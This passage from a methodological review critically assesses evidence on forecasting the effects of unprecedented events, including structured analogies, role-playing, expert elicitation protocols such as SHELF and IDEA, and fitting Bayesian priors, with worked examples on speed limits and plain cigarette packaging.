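5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a fixed rule.

Green and Armstrong used the outcome of each expert's highest-rated analogue as the forecast. For example, one expert compared a hostile takeover bid by a telephone company to a bank takeover, which she rated 8, and to two other mergers, which she rated 4 and 3. The bank takeover had succeeded at about the price first offered, so that became her forecast. The telephone company actually bought only the target's mobile phone business.

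The takeover was one of eight real conflicts in the experiment. Others included a nurses' pay dispute, a threatened strike by professional sports players and a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Green and Armstrong disguised most of them and asked experts recruited by email to choose what had happened from three to six listed outcomes. Choosing at random would be right 28% of the time. Experts using their own judgement were right in 32% of 106 forecasts, and those using the procedure were right in 46% of 97 (averaging over the eight conflicts). When the expert had thought of at least two analogues and had direct experience of the closest, through her own life or that of someone close to her, the figure was 60%. Green and Armstrong reported the same main results in the published study in 2007.

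The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict, so switching one forecast between right and wrong would typically change it by about four points. Other kinds of experience did not help. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with fewer, and so did experts who rated themselves as more familiar with similar conflicts.

The comparison between 32% and 46% is also weaker than it looks, because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. The questionnaire on analogies took more work, and fewer people returned it. Some who did could not think of any analogues, and Green and Armstrong counted their 44 forecasts as "unaided". They argued that this favoured unaided judgement, since these forecasts were slightly more accurate than the others in that group. But it also left the analogy group with only the experts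 who had found an analogue, and they may have known more about the conflict in question. In the water dispute, which had the largest gain in accuracy, all eight "unaided" forecasts came from experts who had looked for analogues and found none. If we count all 44 forecasts towards the method the experts were asked to use, that method was right about 42% of the time, compared with about a third for experts who received no instructions about analogies.

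One comparison within the study avoids this problem. After describing their analogues, the experts made their own predictions, and in 22 cases these contradicted the analogues. The experts were right in 25% of those cases, while the fixed rule, applied to their answers about the analogues, was right in 45%. This suggests that some experts collected useful information and then ignored it, although 22 cases are too few to be sure.

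Using more of the analogues did not improve the forecasts. Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that used all 210 analogues, for example by counting them or adding up their similarity ratings, and these were right only 39% or 40% of the time. This may be because a strike and a settlement can't be sensibly averaged, so errors in different analogues can't partly cancel out as they can when the outcome is a number.

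### Acting the conflict out

Simulated interaction does not require any analogues. People play the parties to a conflict and negotiate with one another, and the decision they reach is the forecast. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) tested this on the same eight conflicts, with students as the players. Their decisions matched the real ones in 62% of 105 forecasts. Game theorists were right in 31% of 101 forecasts, the same rate as students using unaided judgement. When 77 academics, students and practitioners guessed how accurate the methods would be, their median guesses were 40% for role-playing and 50% for game theorists.

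The table compares the methods by the percentage of right answers.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Artists' protest | 17 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Sports players' pay | 25 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
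| Sales through supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| Water dispute | 33 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 | 62 |

Most of the gain from structured analogies comes from the players' pay dispute and the water dispute. In the other six conflicts, unaided experts averaged 31% and structured analogies averaged 36%. Simulated interaction was more consistent, and the role-players' most common decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts.

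Green points out that eight conflicts are a small sample and that there is no sign the game theorists built formal models. Role-playing also suits questions in which a few parties respond to one another. It might help predict whether tobacco companies will cut their prices after a new law, but five students cannot act out the decisions of several million smokers.

Neither experiment tested whether people can judge how large an effect will be. The forecasters chose from a short list of decisions, so they did not need to estimate a size or say how unsure they were. The researchers wrote most of the lists after the conflicts had ended, but someone estimating an unprecedented effect has no such list. Nearly right answers also counted as wrong. Green tried to correct for this by asking five people to rate how useful each answer would have been, from 0 to 10. Simulated interaction scored 6.6 on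 average and the game theorists 4.3, against 4.1 for random choice. But these ratings are still of predicted decisions, which are outcomes rather than effects.

### Tests with numerical answers

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts for numerical forecasts. A government in the European Union was about to offer students up to €400 towards a laptop, and to offer parents internet safety training with a free two-month broadband subscription. No similar schemes had existed there. The researchers invited 300 experts, and 55 took part. They predicted what share of students would buy a laptop, how many weeks it would take for half of the students to join, and what shares of parents would complete the training, obtain a certificate and take the broadband offer.

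Twenty experts forecast using unaided judgement, and their errors averaged 95% of the true figure. Another 20 recalled analogues and rated their similarity before making their own forecasts. Their errors averaged 87%, which Nikolopoulos and colleagues report as an 8.4% improvement. The improvement depends on the question about weeks, where a few unaided experts were very far off. Without that question, the average error is about 65% for unaided judgement and 72% for analogies. The experts who used analogies did better on three of the five questions and worse on the other two. In the worst case, their forecasts of the share of parents who would take the broadband offer missed the actual 15% by an average of 29 percentage points.

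Recalling analogues did not make the experts better calibrated either. Their 90% ranges contained the true figure 36% of the time, compared with 38% for the unaided experts. Most of the experts asked to recall analogues had few to draw on, since they recalled about one per scheme on average.

The most accurate forecasts came from five experts who met over dinner, shared their analogues and agreed on a figure for each question. Their average error was 43%. But this was a single group, and all five ranked high on the researchers' measure of expertise. Before any discussion, their individual forecasts were already better on average than those of the 20 experts who had used analogies alone, on all five questions. Comparing one agreed figure with the average error of separate individuals also favours the group, because combining forecasts cancels some errors. The study therefore can't show how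 much the discussion of analogues added. (Ten experts in a two-round Delphi survey had an average error of 69%.)

Like the conflict experiments, this study did not measure effects in the strict sense. In the end, 87% of eligible students bought a laptop, but some would have bought one without the subsidy, and nobody asked the experts to estimate how many.

Other studies with numerical answers have had mixed results. Green and Armstrong describe a 1994 experiment in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic and were twice as likely as the others to finish within their own estimate. A 1993 marketing study, which covered only two products, found that a formal method of predicting sales from similar promotions did no better than an expert buyer.

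*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) offers the most direct support for using many analogues. In its study of private-equity investments, a reference class worked better than a few analogues familiar to the investor. In its second study, film revenue forecasts that weighted past films by similarity were more accurate than regression models based on a film's characteristics. Film revenues are a good test because forecasts can be checked against the actual figures. The investment evidence is harder to interpret. In a similar exercise described in McKinsey Quarterly, a private-equity team expected a return of about 50%, more than double what the most similar investments had earned. That gap is a good reason to suspect optimism, but it does not show what the investment went on to earn.

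### Later evidence

The developers of structured analogies remain the method's strongest advocates. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) reports an average error reduction of 48% across five comparisons. Error fell by 21% in the original experiment and by 8.4% in the study of the two government schemes. The benefit seems to vary widely with the setting and how researchers measure it. No one appears to have repeated the conflict experiment with random assignment.

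The largest recent study, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers forecasting in general. The researchers used a language model to score 55,463 written explanations from a 2011 to 2015 geopolitical forecasting tournament for 60 patterns of reasoning, including the use of analogies and of base rates from comparable cases. A combined score predicted accuracy moderately well for forecasters over a season (correlation 0.51) and weakly for single forecasts (0.19). Karvetski and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that the use of comparison classes was among the features most closely associated with accurate forecasters.

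This is much more data than eight conflicts or five questions provide, and the association is encouraging. But good forecasters may use comparison classes because they are careful people, so telling others to use them might help less than the association suggests. The questions also had yes-or-no answers, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date, so this evidence is about the probabilities of events, not the sizes of effects.

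## How experts are asked for direction and size

An expert who has found analogues still has to turn them into a number, and her number depends partly on how someone asks for it. Statisticians and psychologists have therefore written protocols that fix each step of an elicitation in advance. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, warn that many of these steps come from practical experience and that few experiments have tested them.

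### Defining the quantity

A question about a speed limit has to specify the city, the period, what counts as an injury, and the baseline, including what would happen to enforcement. Otherwise, experts will answer different questions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends that at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft questions for ambiguity.

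Experts may find the parameters of a statistical model hard to think about, so it helps to ask them about things they could observe. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes an approach in which the analyst asks about outcomes and works back to the parameters. For example, a road-safety expert can picture the number of injuries in a city more easily than a coefficient in an equation.

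An effect is harder to ask about than an outcome because it is the difference between two outcomes. Suppose an expert expects 350 to 550 injuries a year under the old limit and 300 to 490 under the new one. These ranges overlap heavily, but she may still be sure the new limit would prevent 40 to 80 injuries, because most of her uncertainty is about traffic, which would raise or lower both figures together. As O'Hagan explains in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, separate distributions for two quantities do not show how the quantities are related. The analyst can avoid the problem by asking for the difference directly.

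Splitting a quantity into parts can also reduce what the experts have to judge. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop, for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health, on how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. The answer depended on the rate of illness in 2012, the change in that rate, and the number of people that age in 2035. There were good data on the 2012 rate and official projections of the population, so the experts only had to estimate the change in the rate.

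### Choosing experts and showing them the evidence

O'Hagan used the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), which he helped to develop. Its guidance recommends four to eight experts who will listen to one another, and advises against inviting anyone who would defer to another panel member. For the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Eminence is a poor basis for choosing experts. Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between credentials or peers' recommendations and the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts.

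The two protocols differ on when to show experts the evidence. In SHELF, everyone reads a dossier before answering and can add to it. This is meant to counter availability bias, the tendency to overweight whatever comes easily to mind, such as a recent case or one's own research. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background data until the experts have answered once, because they may anchor on it, starting from a figure they have seen and adjusting it too little. For an effect without precedent, the dossier would consist largely of analogues, so the compiler's choice of analogues would partly determine the answer. But without a dossier, the experts' first answers may depend on the few cases they happen to remember.

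### Direction and reasons

Neither protocol's standard format has a separate question about direction. If the quantity is a change, the sign of the answer gives the direction. An expert who says that a speed limit will prevent between −10 and 150 injuries is allowing for a small increase in injuries. An analyst can also ask how likely injuries are to rise.

Experts' reasons matter because two experts can give the same number for different reasons. One may expect a small fall in injuries because few drivers will slow down. Another may expect the same small fall because a large drop on main roads will be mostly offset by a rise on side streets, as drivers divert onto them. If the city then decides to close the side streets to through traffic, only the second expert has a reason to change her estimate.

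Bolger and Wright argue that seeing other people's reasons is key to experts improving their answers in a Delphi survey. Asking experts why an answer could be wrong may also help. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite experiments in which considering alternatives made people less overconfident.

### Asking for a range

In SHELF, each expert first writes down the lowest and highest values she finds plausible. The facilitator then asks her to imagine hearing a report that the true value lies just outside this range. She should widen the range unless she would think the report was probably mistaken. Next she gives a median, which she thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and splits each half in the same way.

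Suppose an expert's plausible range for injuries prevented is −10 to 150, her median is 60 and her quartiles are 40 and 85. She is giving a 25% probability to each of four intervals: below 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 85, and above 85. She can check this by asking whether she would rather bet that the true value is between 40 and 85 or outside that range. If she has a preference, she should move the quartiles. Some facilitators ask for tertiles instead, which divide the possibilities into three equally likely parts.

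O'Hagan prefers quartiles and tertiles to 95% ranges because people have trouble judging small probabilities. He asked one small sample of people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a trip that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both sets of answers averaged about 90 minutes, although the "almost sure" time should have been longer.

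The IDEA protocol uses a four-step question instead. The expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the first two. The analyst stretches or shrinks everyone's ranges to the same confidence level so that the experts can compare them. If *B* is the best guess, *L* the lowest value, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the standard level, then

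new lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S* ÷ *C*

and the upper limit works the same way. An expert who says 30 to 105, with a best guess of 60 and 60% confidence, gets an 80% range of 20 to 120. Stretching in proportion is simple but makes the range too narrow if her beliefs follow a bell curve, in which case the 80% range would be about 14 to 129. Hemming and colleagues use the adjusted ranges mainly to start the discussion, and tell experts to correct any that don't match their beliefs.

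Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step question in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. According to the abstract quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, 68.1% of the 80% ranges contained the truth, so the ranges were still too narrow. The researchers call this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies asked different experts different questions. Hu and Simmons also cite a 2004 experiment in which asking for the lower and upper limits separately, instead of as a range, slightly reduced overconfidence.

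A more visual method is to divide the plausible range into about ten bins and have the expert spread counters over them. With 20 counters, each represents a 5% probability. O'Hagan says experts find this simple, but worries that they will arrange the counters into a pleasing shape instead of thinking about probabilities. *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* describes a test of a digital version on nine university-educated adults. Three did not understand what the counters meant in at least one of the versions they tried. All nine still said the resulting curve accurately represented their beliefs, so an expert's approval of a curve is weak evidence that it is right.

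Training may help experts who give ranges that are too narrow. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence. Hanea and colleagues know of no rigorous test of training as part of a full elicitation.

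### Feedback, discussion and revision

Next, the analyst shows the experts what their answers imply, often as a curve, and lets them revise those answers. Delphi, SHELF and IDEA all begin with private answers but differ in what happens afterwards. The table describes the version of Delphi that the European Food Safety Authority adapted to collect probability distributions.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
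| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | Private | Private | Private |
| Contact between experts | None directly; they see anonymous summaries | Open discussion, ideally face to face | Discussion in person or remotely, with answers shown under code names |
| Later answers | Private, in one or more further rounds | The group agrees on one distribution | Private, in one further round |
| Final result | Average or other formula | The agreed distribution | Average or other formula |

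Delphi prevents a senior or talkative member from dominating, but misunderstandings are harder to clear up when nobody meets. The food safety authority's first attempt failed because experts had not read or not fully understood the emailed instructions.

In an IDEA elicitation, the discussion is for sharing evidence and clarifying what the question means. Hemming and colleagues give an example in which participants estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that it raised the group average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion helped, but using the median of the first answers would also have removed most of the error.

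SHELF is the only one of the three methods in which the group has to agree. The experts decide together what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing their answers and hearing the discussion, but the facilitator does not ask them to adopt the same opinion themselves. The facilitator often changes the type of question at this point, for example by naming three values and asking for the probability of exceeding each, because the experts might otherwise bargain over their medians. O'Hagan says that in his experience, groups have always managed to agree.

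But a group can agree on a range that is too narrow. In the workshop on long-term illness, the group put the probability that the rate would rise by more than 4% at 20%, although four of the five experts had privately put it at 25% or more. O'Hagan recalls that they had reasons for the lower figure, but nobody recorded them. Their final curve also ruled out a fall of more than 2%, which they accepted as a good enough approximation. Such an approximation would matter more if the main question were whether a law could do harm.

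*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) suggests that seeking consensus may suit questions with little evidence, because experts can learn from one another. It also suggests that consensus may be less suitable when the aim is to decide what further research to commission, because it can hide disagreement. Both considerations apply to many effects without precedent. One solution is to hold the discussion but publish the experts' private answers alongside the consensus.

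There is little evidence on which protocol is most accurate. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare them properly. They report that discussion usually improves a group's judgements, and that experts in IDEA studies tend to keep their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change. However, Hanea and Hemming helped to develop IDEA, and O'Hagan helped to develop SHELF.

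### Numbers in the question

O'Hagan tested anchoring on about 180 people attending his courses. He asked how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and how likely it was that they had more than 2 million. On average, people who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions than those who got the 2 million question first. Reading the larger number first seems to have raised their estimates.

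DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, looked for similar distortions in forecasts of effects. They recruited 106 people, mostly academics, doctoral students and other researchers, who made 772 forecasts about three field experiments whose results nobody yet knew. The experiments evaluated home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, training for teachers of entrepreneurship in Rwanda, and transfers of cash and other help to poor households in Burkina Faso. DellaVigna and colleagues randomly varied four features of the questionnaire. The table shows the average forecast in standard deviations, which makes effects on different outcomes comparable.

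| Feature | First version | Average | Second version | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect in the worked example | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Units | Original | 0.16 | Standard deviations | 0.17 |
| How people answered | Typing | 0.16 | Slider | 0.17 |
| Limits of the slider | ±0.5 | 0.12 | ±1.0 | 0.21 |

Only the slider's limits made a clear difference. Forecasts were 75% higher on average with the wider slider. Only one person using the narrower slider chose its maximum, so the difference did not arise because it cut off high answers. People may have anchored on the limits or taken them as a hint about what was reasonable. The results of the experiments were still unknown, so DellaVigna and colleagues could not tell which slider gave more accurate forecasts.

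They suggest that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for similar projects, because the averages were precise. But this precision only means that another panel answering the same questionnaire would give a similar average. Adding more people would not correct an error that the slider caused in everyone's answers. Letting experts set their own limits first, as in SHELF, avoids this problem.

The categories in a question can similarly influence the answers, because people tend to spread probability too evenly over the options they see. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single category for fewer than 60 medals gave it an average probability of 7.7%, while those who saw it split into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50" gave the two parts 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but if the effect is real, splitting "injuries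 rise" into a slight rise and a large one could make experts appear more worried about harm.

### A biased literature

Careful questioning cannot correct errors in the evidence experts have read. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, point out that published studies tend to exaggerate effects, because journals prefer statistically significant results and a small study can usually reach significance only with a large estimate. Experts who rely on these studies will exaggerate too. If they have all read the same ones, averaging their answers or letting them confer will not remove the error.

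A small pilot study is not a good substitute for asking experts. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, 94 of 100 treated patients survive, compared with 90 of 100 untreated patients. The estimated effect is a rise in survival of four percentage points, but the result is compatible with anything from a four-point fall to a twelve-point rise.

### Asking about individuals instead of the average

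Gelman and colleagues propose that the expert think about how the effect varies from person to person and derive the average from that. She starts with *X*, the effect when the treatment works as intended, correcting any published figure for exaggeration. Since real conditions are less favourable, she assumes that effects range from about zero to *X* and takes the midpoint. She then allows for people on whom the treatment has no effect at all, such as patients who don't take their pills. This gives

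average effect ≈ (1 − share unaffected) × 0.5 × *X*

Suppose a tutoring programme raises test scores by 8 points when it works as intended. The midpoint between zero and 8 is 4 points. If half of the pupils don't attend or pay attention, the average effect across all pupils is 2 points. Gelman and colleagues suggest assuming by default that 50% of people are unaffected in medicine and social science, and 90% in marketing, where most people ignore the message. With 90% unaffected, the average effect in this example would be 0.4 points.

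Thinking about individuals can reveal that an average is implausible. A doctor planning a trial of a drug for high-risk coronavirus patients told the statisticians that a 25-point rise in survival was a conservative guess. For every 1,000 patients treated, the drug would have to save at least 250 who would otherwise have died. The average also depends heavily on who is in the study. If doctors could select patients so that treatment would save 65% of them, survival would rise by 65 points. In a broader group, where 60% would live and 20% would die whether or not they were treated, it could rise by at most 20 points.

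In another example, Gelman and colleagues consider how much knowing someone in a social group, such as gay people, changes a person's views on a related political issue. They suppose that a third of people are open to persuasion, and that of these, 40% move up one point on a five-point scale and 10% move down one. The average effect is then one third of 0.3, or 0.1 points. An earlier study had found effects of mostly 0.05 to 0.1, but Gelman and colleagues had seen those results before making the calculation, and they acknowledge that several of its numbers are arbitrary.

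The defaults are rules of thumb. Gelman and colleagues tried versions of the procedure in interviews with only three researchers. Each gave an average effect for a study they were planning, then described the people likely to benefit most and least and estimated how common each group was. All three liked the exercise, although one ended with the same estimate as before and another got an average he found implausible. They had trouble describing people between the two extremes, which is a reason to prefer the simpler formula. The interviews could not show whether either version makes estimates more accurate.

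The formula works best for treatments that act on one person at a time. Smokers who ignore plain packs may still smoke more if the packs make cigarettes cheaper, so it is hard to say what share of them the law leaves unaffected. The formula always gives an average in the same direction as *X*, so the expert has to decide the direction first.

Variation between people also doesn't show how uncertain the expert is about the average. She could be sure that the tutoring programme raises scores by 2 points on average while knowing that it helps some pupils far more than others. To get a range for the average, the analyst has to ask how unsure the expert is about each part of the formula. If *X* could be between 4 and 12 points and the share of pupils unaffected between 30% and 70%, the average effect could be between 0.6 and 4.2 points.

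## Turning a judged direction and size into a prior distribution

An expert who gives a median and a range has described only a few points of her distribution, and the analyst has to fill in the rest. He usually picks a family of curves, such as the bell-shaped normal family, and finds the curve in that family that best matches her answers.

### Fitting a curve

A normal curve is determined by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures its spread. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, and 95% lies within 1.96. Any two quantiles are therefore enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation, as Gill and Walker (2005) explain in *Elicited Priors for Bayesian Model Specifications in Political Science Research*. If an expert gives more than two quantiles, usually no normal curve passes through all of them, so Gill and Walker use regression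 to find the closest one.

Suppose, as before, that an expert's median estimate of the injuries a speed limit will prevent is 60, with quartiles of 40 and 85. The quartiles of a normal curve are 1.35 standard deviations apart. Hers are 45 injuries apart, so the standard deviation is about 33. A normal curve with that standard deviation and a mean of 60 gives a 4% chance that injuries will rise.

The expert never stated this 4%, and it depends on the family of curves the analyst chooses. Student's *t* curves look like normal curves but have fatter tails. The one with three degrees of freedom can have the same median and quartiles, yet it gives a 7% chance of a rise. Both curves fit her quartiles equally well, so if the chance of harm matters, the analyst should ask her for it directly.

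Few analysts seem to check how much the choice of distribution matters. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials and found only one that reported comparing several distributions. Researchers often kept a poorly fitting curve because it was mathematically convenient. Some experts thought their answers had to be symmetrical because they had seen so many normal curves in their statistics training.

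### The packaging experts' prior

The typical expert on plain cigarette packaging expected it to change adult smoking by −1 percentage point, with a 99% range of −2.25 to 0. In *Impact of plain packaging of tobacco products on smoking*, Pechey and colleagues converted each expert's range to a standard deviation by dividing its width by 5.2, because 99% of a normal curve lies within 2.6 standard deviations of its mean. For the typical range, this gives 2.25 ÷ 5.2, or about 0.43 points.

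A normal curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.43 gives about a 1% chance that smoking rises. Its 99% range, −2.1 to 0.1, differs slightly from the experts' range, which extended further below −1 than above it.

The 1% chance of a rise depends heavily on treating the range as a true 99% range. If it were only a 90% range, the standard deviation would be 0.68 and the chance of a rise about 7%. Experts' ranges are often too narrow, which is a reason to widen the curve. However, Gill and Walker cite research in which people asked for 99% intervals took them to mean near-certainty and set the limits too far apart.

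### Revising the prior with data

Chipty later estimated that the packaging changes had altered smoking by −0.55 points. She did not publish a standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an estimate, but her 95% interval of −1.01 to −0.095 implies one of about 0.23. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the new estimate is *x* with standard error *t*, then

revised mean = (*m* ÷ *s*² + *x* ÷ *t*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *t*²)

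revised standard deviation = 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *t*²)

The revised mean averages the two sources, giving more weight to the more precise one. Here 1 ÷ *s*² is about 5.3 and 1 ÷ *t*² is about 18.4, so Chipty's estimate gets 77% of the weight and the experts get 23%. The revised mean is −0.65 and the revised standard deviation is 0.21.

The table repeats the calculation with a prior twice as wide and with a sceptical prior. Gill and Walker describe sceptical priors as starting from the assumption that there is no effect, so this one has a mean of zero.

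| Prior | Mean and standard deviation | Chance of a rise | Revised mean | Revised 95% range | Revised chance of a rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' | −1, 0.43 | 1% | −0.65 | −1.05 to −0.25 | 0.1% |
| Twice as wide | −1, 0.87 | 12% | −0.58 | −1.02 to −0.14 | 0.5% |
| Sceptical | 0, 0.43 | 50% | −0.43 | −0.83 to −0.02 | 2% |

All three priors lead to a probable fall of about half a point. But these revised figures use Chipty's standard error without adjustment, and it covers only the uncertainty within her model. It does not cover the possibility that she modelled the trend in smoking wrongly, which was the main dispute among the later studies.

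Her estimate also measures a slightly different effect from the one the experts predicted. It includes the effect of the larger health warnings, which probably makes it bigger, but it averages over 34 months, which may make it smaller. In her own illustration, a policy that makes young people 20% less likely to start smoking and 20% more likely to quit lowers overall smoking by 0.07 points after one year, 0.13 after two and 0.18 after three. If the packs' effect grew this way, its average over 34 months would be smaller than its size at two years.

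An analyst can allow for this mismatch by adding uncertainty to the estimate. The data can't show how much to add, so he has to make another judgement. Suppose he thinks the two effects could easily differ by 0.3 points in either direction, and treats 0.3 as the standard deviation of the difference. The standard error then rises from 0.23 to √(0.23² + 0.3²), or 0.38, and the revised mean moves back to −0.75, closer to the experts' figure.

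### When the expert knows only the direction

Some experts are sure that a law will reduce injuries but have little idea by how much. An analyst can represent this with a distribution that covers only reductions, but still has to choose its scale. A prior meant to avoid that choice can imply an absurdly large effect. In a city with 500 injuries a year, a prior that makes every reduction from 0 to 500 equally likely implies an average reduction of 250, or half of all injuries.

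Very wide curves centred on zero have a similar problem. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, advise against practically flat priors. For example, a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 injuries gives a 31% chance that the law will prevent more injuries than the city has.

Base rates or analogues are a better source for the scale. Suppose they suggest a median of 60 injuries prevented. An exponential curve needs no other number, and it makes small reductions more likely than large ones. With this median, it gives a 6% chance that the law prevents fewer than five injuries and a 12.5% chance that it prevents more than 180. A log-normal curve suits an expert who thinks in multiples. If she is 90% sure that the true number is within a factor of three of her median, her 90% range is 20 to 180. This curve gives about one chance in 10,000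 of fewer than five injuries prevented, so an expert who thinks the law might do almost nothing should not use it.

Both curves give an increase in injuries a probability of zero, and no later evidence can change that. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible effect by a measure of how well that effect predicts the data, so if the prior probability is zero, the result is zero whatever the data.

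Suppose someone is certain that plain packs reduce smoking and uses an exponential prior with an average fall of 1 point. A large study then finds that the packs raised smoking by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.1. Her revised distribution has an average fall of about 0.02 points, and she is still certain that the packs reduce smoking. More studies like this would move her estimate closer to zero but never past it. If she had instead given a 1% probability to a rise, and used the same size distribution for rises as for falls, this one study would have made her more than 99.99% sure of a rise.

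The interviewer had told the packaging experts that a value outside their typical range should be extremely surprising, but such a value is still possible. The range ending at exactly zero is therefore not a reason to use a one-sided prior.

### When the direction is in doubt

In a normal prior, the mean and spread determine the probability of a rise. A mixture prior lets the expert state that probability directly. She gives separate probabilities for a fall, no effect and a rise, then describes how large a fall or a rise would be.

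Suppose someone new to the packaging debate gives a 70% probability to a fall in smoking, 20% to no effect and 10% to a rise. She expects a fall to average 1 point and a rise to average 0.5 points, and the analyst uses an exponential curve for each. An estimate like Chipty's is about 5.5 times as probable if the packs reduce smoking as if they have no effect, and about 37 times as probable as if they increase smoking. Updating her probabilities on that estimate gives 95% for a fall, 5% for no effect and 0.4% for a rise.

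This answer depends on the sizes as well as on the three probabilities. If she had been less sure about size and let falls average 10 points, the same estimate would have left her only 74% sure of a fall, and her probability of no effect would have risen from 20% to 24%. Most of the falls she allowed for would have been much larger than half a point, so Chipty's small estimate would have counted against them. Lindley's paradox is an extreme version of this. In a mixture, a vague size distribution favours "no effect", so it is not a cautious default.

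The mixture also treats "no effect" as exactly zero. Few laws have no effect, so this category usually stands for effects too small to matter, and the expert should know what size counts as too small. Giving the category a positive probability lets data support the conclusion that the law did nothing, which is impossible with a single smooth curve because it always gives an effect of exactly zero a probability of zero.

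### When data contradict the prior

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines prior-data conflict as data "notably inconsistent with the prior distribution". A common check compares the new estimate with what the prior predicted. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a description of a software package for building priors, gives a version for normal curves:

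*z* = (*x* − *m*) ÷ √(*s*² + *t*²)

The denominator combines the uncertainty in the prior and in the estimate. For the packaging figures, *z* is 0.45 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.9. If the prior were right, an estimate at least this far from −1 would occur 36% of the time, so there is no sign of conflict.

Suppose instead that Chipty had found a rise of 0.5 points. Then *z* would be about 3, and an estimate that far from −1 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The formula for the revised mean would still give an answer, a rise of 0.16 points. The revised standard deviation would be 0.21, as before, because its formula doesn't depend on whether the prior and the data agree. Anyone who saw only the result couldn't tell that the experts had expected a fall and the data had shown a rise.

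The FDA recommends simulating possible conflicts between the prior and the data before a trial begins, and describes priors that lose influence when such conflicts occur. One of these is also a mixture, but of an informative curve and a vague one. For example, an analyst could give 80% of the weight to the packaging experts' curve and 20% to a curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. After Chipty's actual estimate, the vague curve's weight falls to 8% and the revised mean is −0.64, almost the same as without that curve. After the imaginary rise of 0.5 points, its weight grows to 86% and the revised mean is +0.45, which depends mostly on the data rather than the experts' view.

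Passing the check is weak evidence for a prior, because a wide prior is compatible with almost any result. Doubling the width of the packaging prior raises the 36% to 62% without making its mean more accurate. Penn's software reports five measures of conflict, but he points out that all of them depend on the same distance between prior and data, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

When a check finds a conflict, it can't show whether the experts or the data are wrong. An analyst who assumes the experts are wrong can replace the prior, and *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief (2026)* cites a method for doing so. But if the analyst adjusts the prior after seeing the results, it no longer records what the experts predicted, so the analyst should publish the original as well.

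### Clinical trials

Most published experience of turning judgements about effects into priors comes from clinical trials. The 41 publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed date from 1996 to 2024, and 28 are applications rather than papers on method. Over half used some version of the SHELF protocol, and all but eight ended with a distribution from a standard family. Very few explained how they had fitted it, unless they had chosen the family in advance.

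Fourteen of the publications concern rare diseases, where trials are small and the prior has more influence. Twelve of these reported training the experts, compared with 10 of the other 27. The methods were otherwise much the same. Morgan and colleagues found no procedure designed for rare diseases, although doctors who have seen few patients may find it harder to judge an effect.

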